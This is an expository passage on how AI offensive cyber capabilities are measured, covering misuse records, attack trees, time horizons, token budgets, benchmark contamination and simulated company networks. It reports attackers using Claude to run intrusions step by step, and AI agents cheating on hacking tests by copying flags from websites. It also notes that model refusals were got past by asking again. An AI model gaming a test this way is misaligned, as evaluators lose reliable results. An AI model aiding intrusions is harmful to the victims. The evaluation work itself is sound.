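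Rodriguez and colleagues also reported that the model succeeded on 40% of challenges in operational security (mostly avoiding detection), 30% in malware development, 11.11% in gathering information and 6.25% in exploiting flaws. If no challenge counts towards two skills, only one set of whole numbers fits these percentages: 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. The last two scores would then rest on one success each. The paper nevertheless listed reconnaissance among the neglected phases in which AI showed significant potential. The records of misuse may support that claim, but one success in nine challenges is weak evidence for it. The result for avoiding detection is stronger, and the paper was right that most tests at the time neglected that skill.

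The published results are solve rates and a chart of where costs might fall, but the method also requires comparing the time or money each stage takes with and without AI. A solve rate of 40% does not show how much labour an attacker would save.

These scores are now out of date. Exploiting flaws was Gemini 2.0 Flash's worst skill, but in June 2026 Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, described their company's Claude Mythos Preview as finding and exploiting flaws at a level approaching the most skilled human researchers. The estimates from the cost survey can still serve as a baseline for newer models, because the experts priced the attacks without AI.

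### What Anthropic saw attackers do

Guru and colleagues mainly studied how attackers use models already on general release. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK they used.

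Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 560 accounts (67%) used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network. Lateral movement made up just 0.7% of all observations. To represent typical misuse, an evaluator would therefore test whether a model can write malware.

An evaluator who cared more about the worst misuse would choose differently. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, 35 for what the model could contribute, and 30 for actual or potential damage. The accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as good a marker of high risk. Part of this link probably comes from the scoring method, because an attacker already moving through a victim's network is likely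 to get more points for damage.

The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. The group stood out because it had built a scaffold in which Claude carried out one step, checked the result and chose the next. People set the overall direction and controlled the final exfiltration of data.

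Guru and colleagues found no entry in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, for an AI that runs a whole chain of attack stages, decides during the attack where to go next, or acts without human intervention. A list of the techniques used in an attack does not show whether the AI devised the attack itself or followed somebody's instructions.

The fact that all 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue does not show that the catalogue was complete, because the researchers had already broken each account's activity down into techniques, which separated the steps from the decisions that connected them. Evaluators could likewise design a set of tests that covers every technique in ATT&CK without ever asking a model to decide what to do next.

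The finding applies to version 18 of the catalogue, which MITRE replaced in April 2026. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing changes with MITRE, and in October MITRE added the AI-related techniques in version 20. New tests should start from that version.

### From incidents to attack trees

Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs, which supplied DeepMind's challenges) designed *CyScenarioBench* to test those decisions. Its researchers study a real incident and extract the attacker's decisions, the constraints and the conditions in the victim's network. They arrange these in an attack tree and build a new environment around it, so that a model cannot succeed by remembering the incident.

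An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. If the goal is to alter a firm's payment records, one branch might go through an accountant's account, which requires the accountant's password and access to the office network. Another might go through a neglected server, which requires a flaw in the server and a connection from there to the finance system. Because the tree lists these requirements, evaluators can see whether a model chose a branch whose requirements it could meet.

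CyScenarioBench tests models at three levels. A task tests one ability, such as writing code. A path is a sequence of steps along one branch, which also tests planning and whether the model can keep track of a long attempt. A campaign simulates the full attack, with obstacles, incomplete information and several possible routes. Some scenarios include simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled, and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions.

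A model that does well on single tasks may still fail to complete a whole path. If it succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, independently, it completes all ten only 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). If it also notices each failure and retries once with the same chance of success, it succeeds at each step 99% of the time and completes all ten 90% of the time. The task scores are identical in the two cases, so testing single tasks would not reveal the difference. Real steps are not independent, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it, which is another reason to test whole paths.

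Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk because they hide a model's failures to combine its skills. But hiding those failures would make the tests overestimate the risk, since a model that can pass each task but cannot combine them will look more dangerous than it is. Single-task tests would underestimate the risk only if the longer setting helped the model, for example by giving it a chance to recover from a mistake.

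Irregular acknowledges that simulated networks cannot fully reproduce the complexity, defences or people of a real organisation, and that its measures of how errors build up over a long attempt are coarse. It also acknowledges that it does not yet fully cover attacks by several cooperating AI agents, or the effect of the settings that control how a model generates text. It keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking how realistic they are.

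The trees may also cause a scoring problem. One of Irregular's measures is how far a model departs from the best sequence of decisions. If the designers based that sequence on what human attackers did, a model that found a better route could score badly.

### What the records leave out

DeepMind, Anthropic and Irregular start from records of what attackers have done. This keeps their tests realistic, but the records have gaps.

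AI companies can record only the misuse they detect. Suppose 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk attackers use a company's model, and the company catches 40% of the low-risk attackers but only 5% of the high-risk ones, who hide better. It will find 360 low-risk attackers and 5 high-risk ones, so high-risk attackers will appear to make up 1.4% of the total when they actually make up 10%. If the company then learns to catch 40% of both groups, the recorded share will rise to 10% even though the attackers have not changed.

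This matters for Anthropic's finding that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, though they also saw more people asking for help with operating inside victims' networks. They selected the 832 accounts because they knew enough about them to identify the techniques used, so the sample may not represent even the accounts that Anthropic caught. Neither Anthropic nor Google can observe an attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer.

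Evaluators will miss less of how attackers use AI if they use records from both AI vendors and security companies. Forrester's analysts claimed in *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, a commentary on the November 2025 case, that only AI vendors can see enough of this use, which now looks too strong. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives guidance on recovering from very fast intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks for AI agents. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into systems with standard tools but left distinctive traces. The company can find such traces without access to an attacker's AI account, but an attacker who used AI only to prepare may leave none for it to find.

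Neither kind includes attacks that nobody has carried out yet because they only make sense with AI. Suppose a break-in by a skilled crew costs $40,000 in labour, and a small dental practice would pay a ransom of $5,000. No crew would attack it, so the records contain no such attacks. If an AI agent can do the work for $500 and one practice in five pays, each attempt brings in $1,000 on average and makes a profit of $500. Attacking thousands of practices would then be profitable, even though every technique is old.

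Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their basket and want it to include anticipated methods as well as current ones. Updates based on incidents will come too late for the first victims. Companies can identify attacks that have never happened by following the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, which is to start from the worst outcomes and trace in workshops how AI might lead to them. People can imagine far more attacks than anyone can test, but evaluators can narrow them down by estimating what would make an attack worthwhile. In the dental example, the limiting factor is the cost per victim, so evaluators could have an agent attack a hundred small simulated practices and check whether the average cost per attempt falls below $1,000.

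## Isolated tasks, time horizons and what a score depends on

Most published scores for AI hacking come from isolated tasks, which are much smaller tests than a hundred simulated dental practices. They are usually capture-the-flag puzzles, each with a single target such as a program or a website. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, has a private collection of 96 such tasks, which it calls its narrow cyber suite. They cover finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

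AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to complete them. To compare new models with old ones, it uses a fixed subset of 70 tasks, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down as follows.

| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of cybersecurity, such as a data analyst | 18 |
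| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years' experience | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years' experience | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years' experience | 8 |

The average score depends heavily on this mix. A model that solved every task at the two lower levels and none above them would score 61%, even though it could not do a practitioner's work. Separate scores for each level are more informative, but the subset has only eight expert tasks, so each task changes the expert score by 12.5 points.

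Models' success rates have risen steeply on both apprentice and expert tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023, and that the best ones managed half by 2025. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time. AISI allowed it 50 million tokens per attempt, so the 73% isn't comparable with a score from a smaller budget.

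A fixed set of tasks also lets AISI compare models released at different times. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did about as well on the 70 tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, at all four levels. This comparison is easier to interpret than a percentage, because it doesn't require knowing how capable a model must be to solve 61% or 73% of the suite.

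### How to calculate a time horizon

A time horizon is another way to make scores easier to interpret. It expresses a model's ability as the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI uses a method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It has four steps:

1. Give every task a human time. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
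2. Run the model several times on each task and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve that shows how the success rate falls as the human time rises.
4. Choose a success rate and read off the human time at which the curve crosses it.

The usual curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the value of t at which p is 50%, and b sets how steeply success falls. Setting p to 80% gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/b), which is always shorter than h.

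AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* interprets one result to mean that, with 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's setup, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as those tasks resemble the ones in the suite. The model itself might take more or less than 16 minutes. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and b sets how steeply. If b were 1, the model would solve half of 64-minute tasks and a fifth of those that take just over four hours. If b were 2, it would solve half of 32-minute tasks and a fifth of 64-minute ones.

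Which success rate matters depends on the threat model. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed might need only 20%, while one who would be caught after a single mistake needs far more than 80%.

The human times matter just as much. In June 2025, Sean Peters, an independent researcher, applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks. Peters (2025) recalls in *Extending cyber task horizons* that the best models then had a 50% horizon of about six minutes. AISI's 50% horizon for mid-2025 was over an hour. Part of the gap may be due to Peters giving each model a single attempt, and part may be due to the human times used. In a discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters agreed that using the times of the fastest teams in hacking contests could have lowered the horizons considerably. If the winning team needs ten minutes for a puzzle that takes an ordinary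 professional an hour, a horizon based on the winners' times will be six times shorter.

An error of that kind has much less effect on the trend. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. Peters's doubling time was roughly five months, close to what others found later. Growth rates are therefore more reliable than any particular horizon in minutes, unless the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones.

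### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon took at most eight months to double. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months. Doubling every eight months multiplies a horizon by 2.8 in a year, and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9.

The two estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The chart behind the eight-month figure goes back to early 2023, whereas the later estimate starts in late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar pattern in its own study with ten security professionals. It estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Progress does seem to have sped up around 2024, but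 someone who saw only the eight-month and 4.7-month figures might think it sped up between November and February.

AISI checked whether its estimate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI's analysis of METR's data on software tasks over the same period gave 4.2 months. This agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates use the same method and many of the same models, so any faults in the method could affect both.

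Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trends in the spring of 2026. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a horizon of 16 minutes would take about 23 months to reach eight hours, but Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more in the suite only about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 was released. This comparison exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking at the time. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend, and it does not appear to have published a new doubling time since.

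### Where the tasks ran out

It would struggle to calculate one from the same suite. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the 2.5-million-token limit.

The fitted curve can locate a model's time horizon only if the model fails some tasks. If it succeeds at everything, a horizon of 50 hours fits the data about as well as one of 500, and the upper end of the estimate is close to meaningless. The lower end is also less certain than it looks. A model that could solve 61% of all the eight-to-twelve-hour tasks that AISI might have written would still solve all of a random six about one time in twenty.

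Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot compute a horizon. The limit keeps the tasks difficult enough to produce a number that AISI can compare over time, but that number then partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. A model that needs two million tokens for a task passes, while one that needs three million fails even if it would eventually have succeeded. Because recent models gain the most from extra tokens, the cap also holds them back the most, so the 4.7-month figure probably understates the pace of progress for an attacker who is willing to pay for more tokens.

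### What a larger budget buys

Stopping a model early used to make little difference to its score, because older models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from an error, and extra tokens mostly just added expense. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released from November 2025 onwards. AISI reran some of its private tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens, and Irregular reran some of its own with 1,000 turns. Both used a tool that condensed the record of earlier steps so that the model could keep track of it. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model's ability.

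A larger token budget can greatly lengthen a time horizon. In the Lyptus study, raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the 50% horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each. If the pattern held, the next 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an attempt with the larger budget might cost up to $1,500. Because testers need many attempts at many tasks, they have to limit the budget, and the score they publish depends on the limit they choose.

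Irregular proposes using the cost per success to decide how much to spend on each attempt. This is the cost of all attempts, including the failures, divided by the number of successes. In an invented example, a model makes 20 attempts at a hard task. At $2 per attempt it succeeds once, so a success costs $40. At $10 it succeeds ten times, and a success costs $20. At $50 it succeeds twelve times, but a success costs $83, because most of the extra money goes on attempts that had already gone wrong. The cost per success is therefore lowest at around $10 per attempt. The cost per success is also close to what a criminal would want to know, and a success rate alone does not provide it.

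A success rate also doesn't show the difference in price between two models that both solve a task every time. On tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. For an attacker planning thousands of attempts, this 45-fold difference could matter more than a few points on a benchmark.

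### Scaffolds, attempts and failures

Scaffolds can make a comparable difference. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model, mainly its instructions, tools and handling of long tasks. The model's score on the same tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before.

The best scaffold for one model may not suit another. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) found that, in contests where agents attack each other's systems while defending their own, a good match between model and scaffold could change results by a factor of up to 2.6. Running every model in the same simple scaffold, as AISI does for its time horizons, makes the comparison consistent but may favour models that suit that scaffold. Better tools also help people with little skill.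 RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes puzzles that non-experts could not solve with the chatbots of August 2025 but can solve now that agents are easy to install.

A score also depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. One laboratory could correctly report the 20%, and another could correctly count the task as solved. AISI reports averages, while Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once.

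A score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold, the budget and the amount of elicitation. "Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes" names only the model, and readers who compare such figures from two laboratories can mistake a difference in budget for a difference between models.

This is one reason why a failure is weaker evidence than a success. Another is chance, since a model that succeeds on 45% of its attempts at a task will still fail five times out of five about one time in twenty. The model may also have refused the task instead of trying and failing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined AISI's tasks, mostly those in reverse engineering, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. If the testers had marked those refusals as failures, they would have measured the model's tendency to refuse, which users can often train out of an open-weight model.

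Testers can make a failure more informative by plotting success against budget and checking whether the curve has flattened. If success is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score reflects the budget limit rather than the limit of the model's ability. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so its results probably overstate slightly how far they trail the closed models.

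### These tasks, or tasks like them

Even a carefully elicited score does not establish what wider set of tasks the benchmark represents. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the February 2026 report NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions that set might have been drawn from. The two estimates are often nearly equal, but their uncertainties are very different.

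Repeated attempts at the same task vary because models are inconsistent. Tasks vary because some are harder than others. If w is the variance within a task, v the variance between tasks, n the number of tasks and k the number of attempts at each, the standard errors are roughly:

- benchmark accuracy: √(w/(nk))
- generalized accuracy: √(v/n + w/(nk))

Suppose a model scores 60% on 70 tasks with five attempts at each, with invented variances of 0.08 within tasks and 0.16 between them. The 95% margin of error is about 3 points for benchmark accuracy and 10 points for generalized accuracy. With 100 attempts per task, the margin for benchmark accuracy shrinks to less than one point, but the margin for generalized accuracy shrinks only to 9.4 because there are still only 70 tasks. With 280 tasks and five attempts at each, the margin for generalized accuracy falls to about 5 points.

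A 6-point lead might therefore show that one model is better than another at AISI's 70 tasks, but not that it is better at hacking tasks of this sort in general. The result on the 70 tasks is enough for someone checking whether a new version of a model has improved on a fixed test. Anyone setting a release threshold needs to know how the model does on such tasks in general, because attackers will also attempt tasks that are not among the 70.

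NIST's main proposal is to analyse results with generalized linear mixed models, which researchers in other fields have long used but AI evaluators mostly have not. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability a, each question has a difficulty d, and log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d, where p is the chance of a correct answer. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. The evaluator assumes the difficulties follow a distribution of known shape, usually a bell curve, and estimates the abilities and difficulties together.

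NIST tried this method on 22 leading models and three well-known question-and-answer benchmarks. The scores were much the same as simple averages, but in many cases had narrower margins of error. The method makes more assumptions than simple averaging does, and if they are wrong, the narrower margins are wrong too, though it offers some ways to check them. None of the three benchmarks involved agents, so the method's benefits for hacking tasks are plausible but unproven.

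The method can also show whether the uncertainty behind a score comes from differences between questions or from varying results on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. On one set, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the other, they more often got the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. This difference would matter a good deal in cybersecurity, because an attacker who can retry will eventually get through a task that the model sometimes completes, but not one that it always fails.

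NIST also found that, on a benchmark of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers misjudged the difficulty. This matters because time horizons are based on the assumption that the time a task takes people is a reasonable guide to its difficulty. AISI concedes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard. If human time is only loosely related to difficulty for models, the fitted curve can still describe average performance, but it will be a poor guide to whether a model can do any particular 16-minute task.

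Evaluators can also score models without using human completion times. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places models on a common scale using an approach inspired by item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with ability and difficulty. A model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task, which would turn a 50% chance into 91%. Kimi K3's estimate had a wider margin of error than the others because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The scale ranks models well, but a minister would find 400 points even harder to interpret than 16 minutes.

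### Saturation

If every system passes a test, no statistical model can make the scores informative. AISI's six longest tasks are the clearest case of saturation in cyber testing, and others report the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which warns that tests designed to stay hard for years now reach saturation within months. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by the end of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin, which sells AI-driven attack testing, had given its agents extra training and expert help. Its result therefore shows what a determined group could get from the technology at the time, but not that any model could do the same without that support.

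Saturation comes earlier for some skills than others. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Irregular's isolated challenges but none of the top-level ones in the company's harder suite, which uses real software and hardware. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models try to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, the best models in the Kimi K3 assessment reached the most serious outcome on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Scores in that middle range can still distinguish between models. When models solve nearly every task, the remaining ones may be broken. Researchers at the South Korean university KAIST checked 210 challenges in a popular benchmark and found 26 with faults such as missing files.

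### Solutions that were already public

A model can also score highly by using solutions that somebody else worked out. NIST calls it solution contamination when a model gets access to information that improperly reveals the solution to a task. The KAIST researchers distinguish between a model memorising the solution in training and looking it up during the test. A recent name for the second is *search-time contamination*, and *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades it by severity, from search results that only point to the benchmark, to pages that discuss the question and so narrow the search, to pages that contain the answer.

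To estimate how much memorised solutions inflate benchmark scores, *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered AI agents in five live hacking contests with previously unpublished challenges. The agents solved 6.3% of these challenges, compared with 14.4% of those in a benchmark drawn from contests held between 2017 and 2023. The models were old when the paper appeared, so only the gap between the two scores is of interest. The gap could be due to memorised solutions or to the live contests being harder.

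In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the challenges the same but told the agents not to use any prior knowledge of the specific challenge. The number solved fell from 49 out of 360 to 35. This supports the same conclusion, but not strongly. Nobody knows how well a model can follow an instruction to ignore what it has memorised, the instruction may also have discouraged legitimate reasoning, and the difference of 14 could be partly due to chance.

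The evidence that agents look up answers is stronger, because lookups leave a record. When the researchers gave one agent a web search tool, its score on the old benchmark rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Its logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which copied a flag directly from a website. The problem was smaller on the 40 tasks of Cybench, another widely used set of contest puzzles. NIST traced three of GPT-5's solves and one by OpenAI's earlier model o3 to solutions on the internet, and found no such cases among the other models it checked.

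Evaluators could cut off internet access to stop agents from looking up answers, but real hackers search the web constantly, and an agent that can't may look weaker than it is. Evaluators could instead read the agent's logs. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that existing methods for detecting contamination assess a whole benchmark rather than individual solves, whereas a record of the agent's steps can show how it obtained a particular flag. The log will show if an agent copied a flag, but a memorised solution is harder to detect because a model that remembers the solution may issue the same commands as one that works it out.

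New challenges avoid both routes, but each live contest sets different problems of unknown difficulty, so higher scores from one contest to the next could reflect better models or easier problems. AISI and Irregular instead keep their tasks private. Outsiders cannot check these tasks, but scores on them can be compared over time as long as the tasks remain secret and hard enough.

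## Simulated company networks with a planted route

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine its skills to take over a company's network, which isolated tasks do not show. The model has to work out which machines matter, reach them through others, remember what it has learned and turn back when a route leads nowhere. In February 2025, AISI was moving most of its commissioning from capture-the-flag tasks to ranges.

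### What a range adds to isolated tasks

In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) explained how the puzzles differ from real networks. Nearly all of them run on Linux servers, whereas office networks are full of Windows machines and industrial sites often use specialised real-time systems. The puzzles' networks are also flat, meaning that every machine can reach every other, so an agent can quickly survey the whole network. In a company, firewalls divide the network into segments, and an attacker may have to control a machine in one segment before seeing the next.

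Competition puzzles rarely contain convincing false leads, because human players would find hours of fruitless searching dull. Ghanem thinks this searching probably contains the bottlenecks that evaluators most want to measure, because an attack on a real company consists largely of exploring things that turn out not to matter.

A good range also spreads clues across its machines in a way that makes sense. A document on one computer might describe how another part of the network is organised, and an agent that remembers this information has an advantage later. Programs that assemble ranges from a stock of parts tend to lose this coherence. Ranges keep it when experts script the network, its services and the attack scenarios by hand, but *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this traditional method as slow and costly. Researchers have begun to use AI agents for some of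 this work.

Ghanem's last two requirements concern monitoring and effects. Few puzzles include realistic defensive monitoring, although Ghanem would probably want to check first whether a model can avoid detection. Finding a hidden string is also a poor substitute for what attackers want. A range can instead record whether the agent got data out of the network or changed the behaviour of a simulated industrial controller.

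Ghanem acknowledges that an evaluator could add any one of these features to an ordinary puzzle, but AISI wanted all of them at once and built mostly from scratch.

### Why suitable ranges were scarce

Organisations have long used cyber ranges, mainly to train people. AISI reviewed the available ranges and found none quite suited to testing leading AI models. Ghanem suggests that the people who could build a convincing company network are busy defending real ones, and that even security teams often lack an up-to-date test copy of their own systems because they would rather spend the time making the real systems safer.

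Training ranges often exist to demonstrate one particular weakness, so their builders limit what students can do and avoid confusing them. An agent in such a range barely has to decide what is worth trying, which is much of the difficulty of a real attack. Some companies had built ranges for AI, but they designed them for the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s, which struggled with different things from today's language models.

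AISI built its networks from virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers with their own operating systems, and ran them on powerful dedicated servers. Most capture-the-flag tasks instead use containers, which are sealed-off groups of programs that share the core of one computer's operating system. Containers start quickly and need little memory, but a container on a Linux computer cannot simply run Windows. AISI considered keeping containers and adding software that imitates firewalls, but it would still have had trouble with other operating systems and with realistic monitoring. Virtual machines gave it control over the layout of the network and let it fairly safely install ordinary commercial software with known flaws left unrepaired. However, they use more memory and computing power, which makes it more expensive to run many copies of a network at once.

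AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. Ghanem says this is because attackers have many ways of getting initial access, and AISI wanted to know what a model could do next. Completing a range therefore does not show that the model could have carried out the whole attack. The extortionists in the earlier example spent 4 of their 25 days getting in.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

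AISI's first two ranges both have a planted route, a chain of weaknesses that its experts put into the network. If a model fails, the testers know there was a route to find, and they can measure how far along it the model got. But a success shows only that the model can find and follow a route where one exists, and a well-maintained network may not have one.

The first range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The longest of AISI's isolated tasks takes an expert 12 hours.

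Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the second range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models took longer to solve it than to solve The Last Ones, even though it has far fewer steps, so step counts can't be used to compare the difficulty of different ranges.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but that it could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI reported these results alongside those of GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded from the newer checkpoint's results that a model's capabilities can change noticeably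 without a new release.

### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are too few to conclude that the newer Mythos Preview was twice as good as GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones. The simple formula for a margin of error is unreliable for such small numbers, so statisticians often use an exact method. Its 95% interval runs from the true success rate at which a model would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time, up to the rate at which it would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time.

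| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

Both results are consistent with any true success rate between 26% and 65%. Overlapping intervals do not by themselves rule out a difference, so a direct comparison is better. Together, the two models succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would split those nine successes six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. This evidence is too weak to be confident that Mythos Preview was better at this range.

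The same calculation applies to the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which also scored 3 and 6 on The Last Ones. The evidence that the newer checkpoint improved is stronger here, because it also completed a range that the older one could not.

If two models' true success rates were 60% and 30%, testers would need about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. According to AISI, one attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85 if it uses the full budget of 100 million tokens, so 40 attempts would cost about $3,400, which a government can afford. Time may be a tighter limit than money, because AISI often has only a short period with a model before its release, and each attempt needs a fresh copy of the network.

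Ten attempts are enough for some decisions. A single genuine success shows that a model can complete the range. Even if GPT-5.5's true success rate were 7%, the bottom of its interval, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

As with isolated tasks, more attempts on the same range would not show how a model performs on other ranges. AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats model comparisons on them as weaker evidence than comparisons on its many isolated tasks.

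### Credit for partial progress

Testers can get more information from each attempt by counting the steps a model completes. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If testers had counted only complete runs, Opus 4.6 would have looked no better than a model that never got past the first step.

Much of the lead, however, came from the three complete attempts. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in total, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

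Step counts also do not show why a model stopped. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says such a result alone cannot show whether the model lacked the security skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and act over a long attempt.

The reason a model fails matters for risk. If a single difficult step stops it, an attacker might buy a tool for that step or do it by hand, and the model could do the rest. If the model loses track of what it has learned, the attacker needs a better scaffold or a better model.

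Testers can investigate why a model stalled by giving it help. AISI's staff sometimes offer a model hints during a hard task to find out how close it is to a solution. Testers could also restart a model at the step where it stalled, with all the information it should have collected by then. If it succeeds, the problem was probably planning or memory, but if it still fails, it probably lacks the skill for that step.

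Another drawback of a chain is that a model can reach the later steps only by completing the earlier ones. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the parts of Cooling Tower that involve ordinary computers. AISI pointed out that its failure therefore did not necessarily show that it was weak at attacking industrial equipment.

Models soon got better at The Last Ones, so evaluators needed harder ranges. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation by the summer of 2026, only months after the first model had finished it.

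### A public set of ranges

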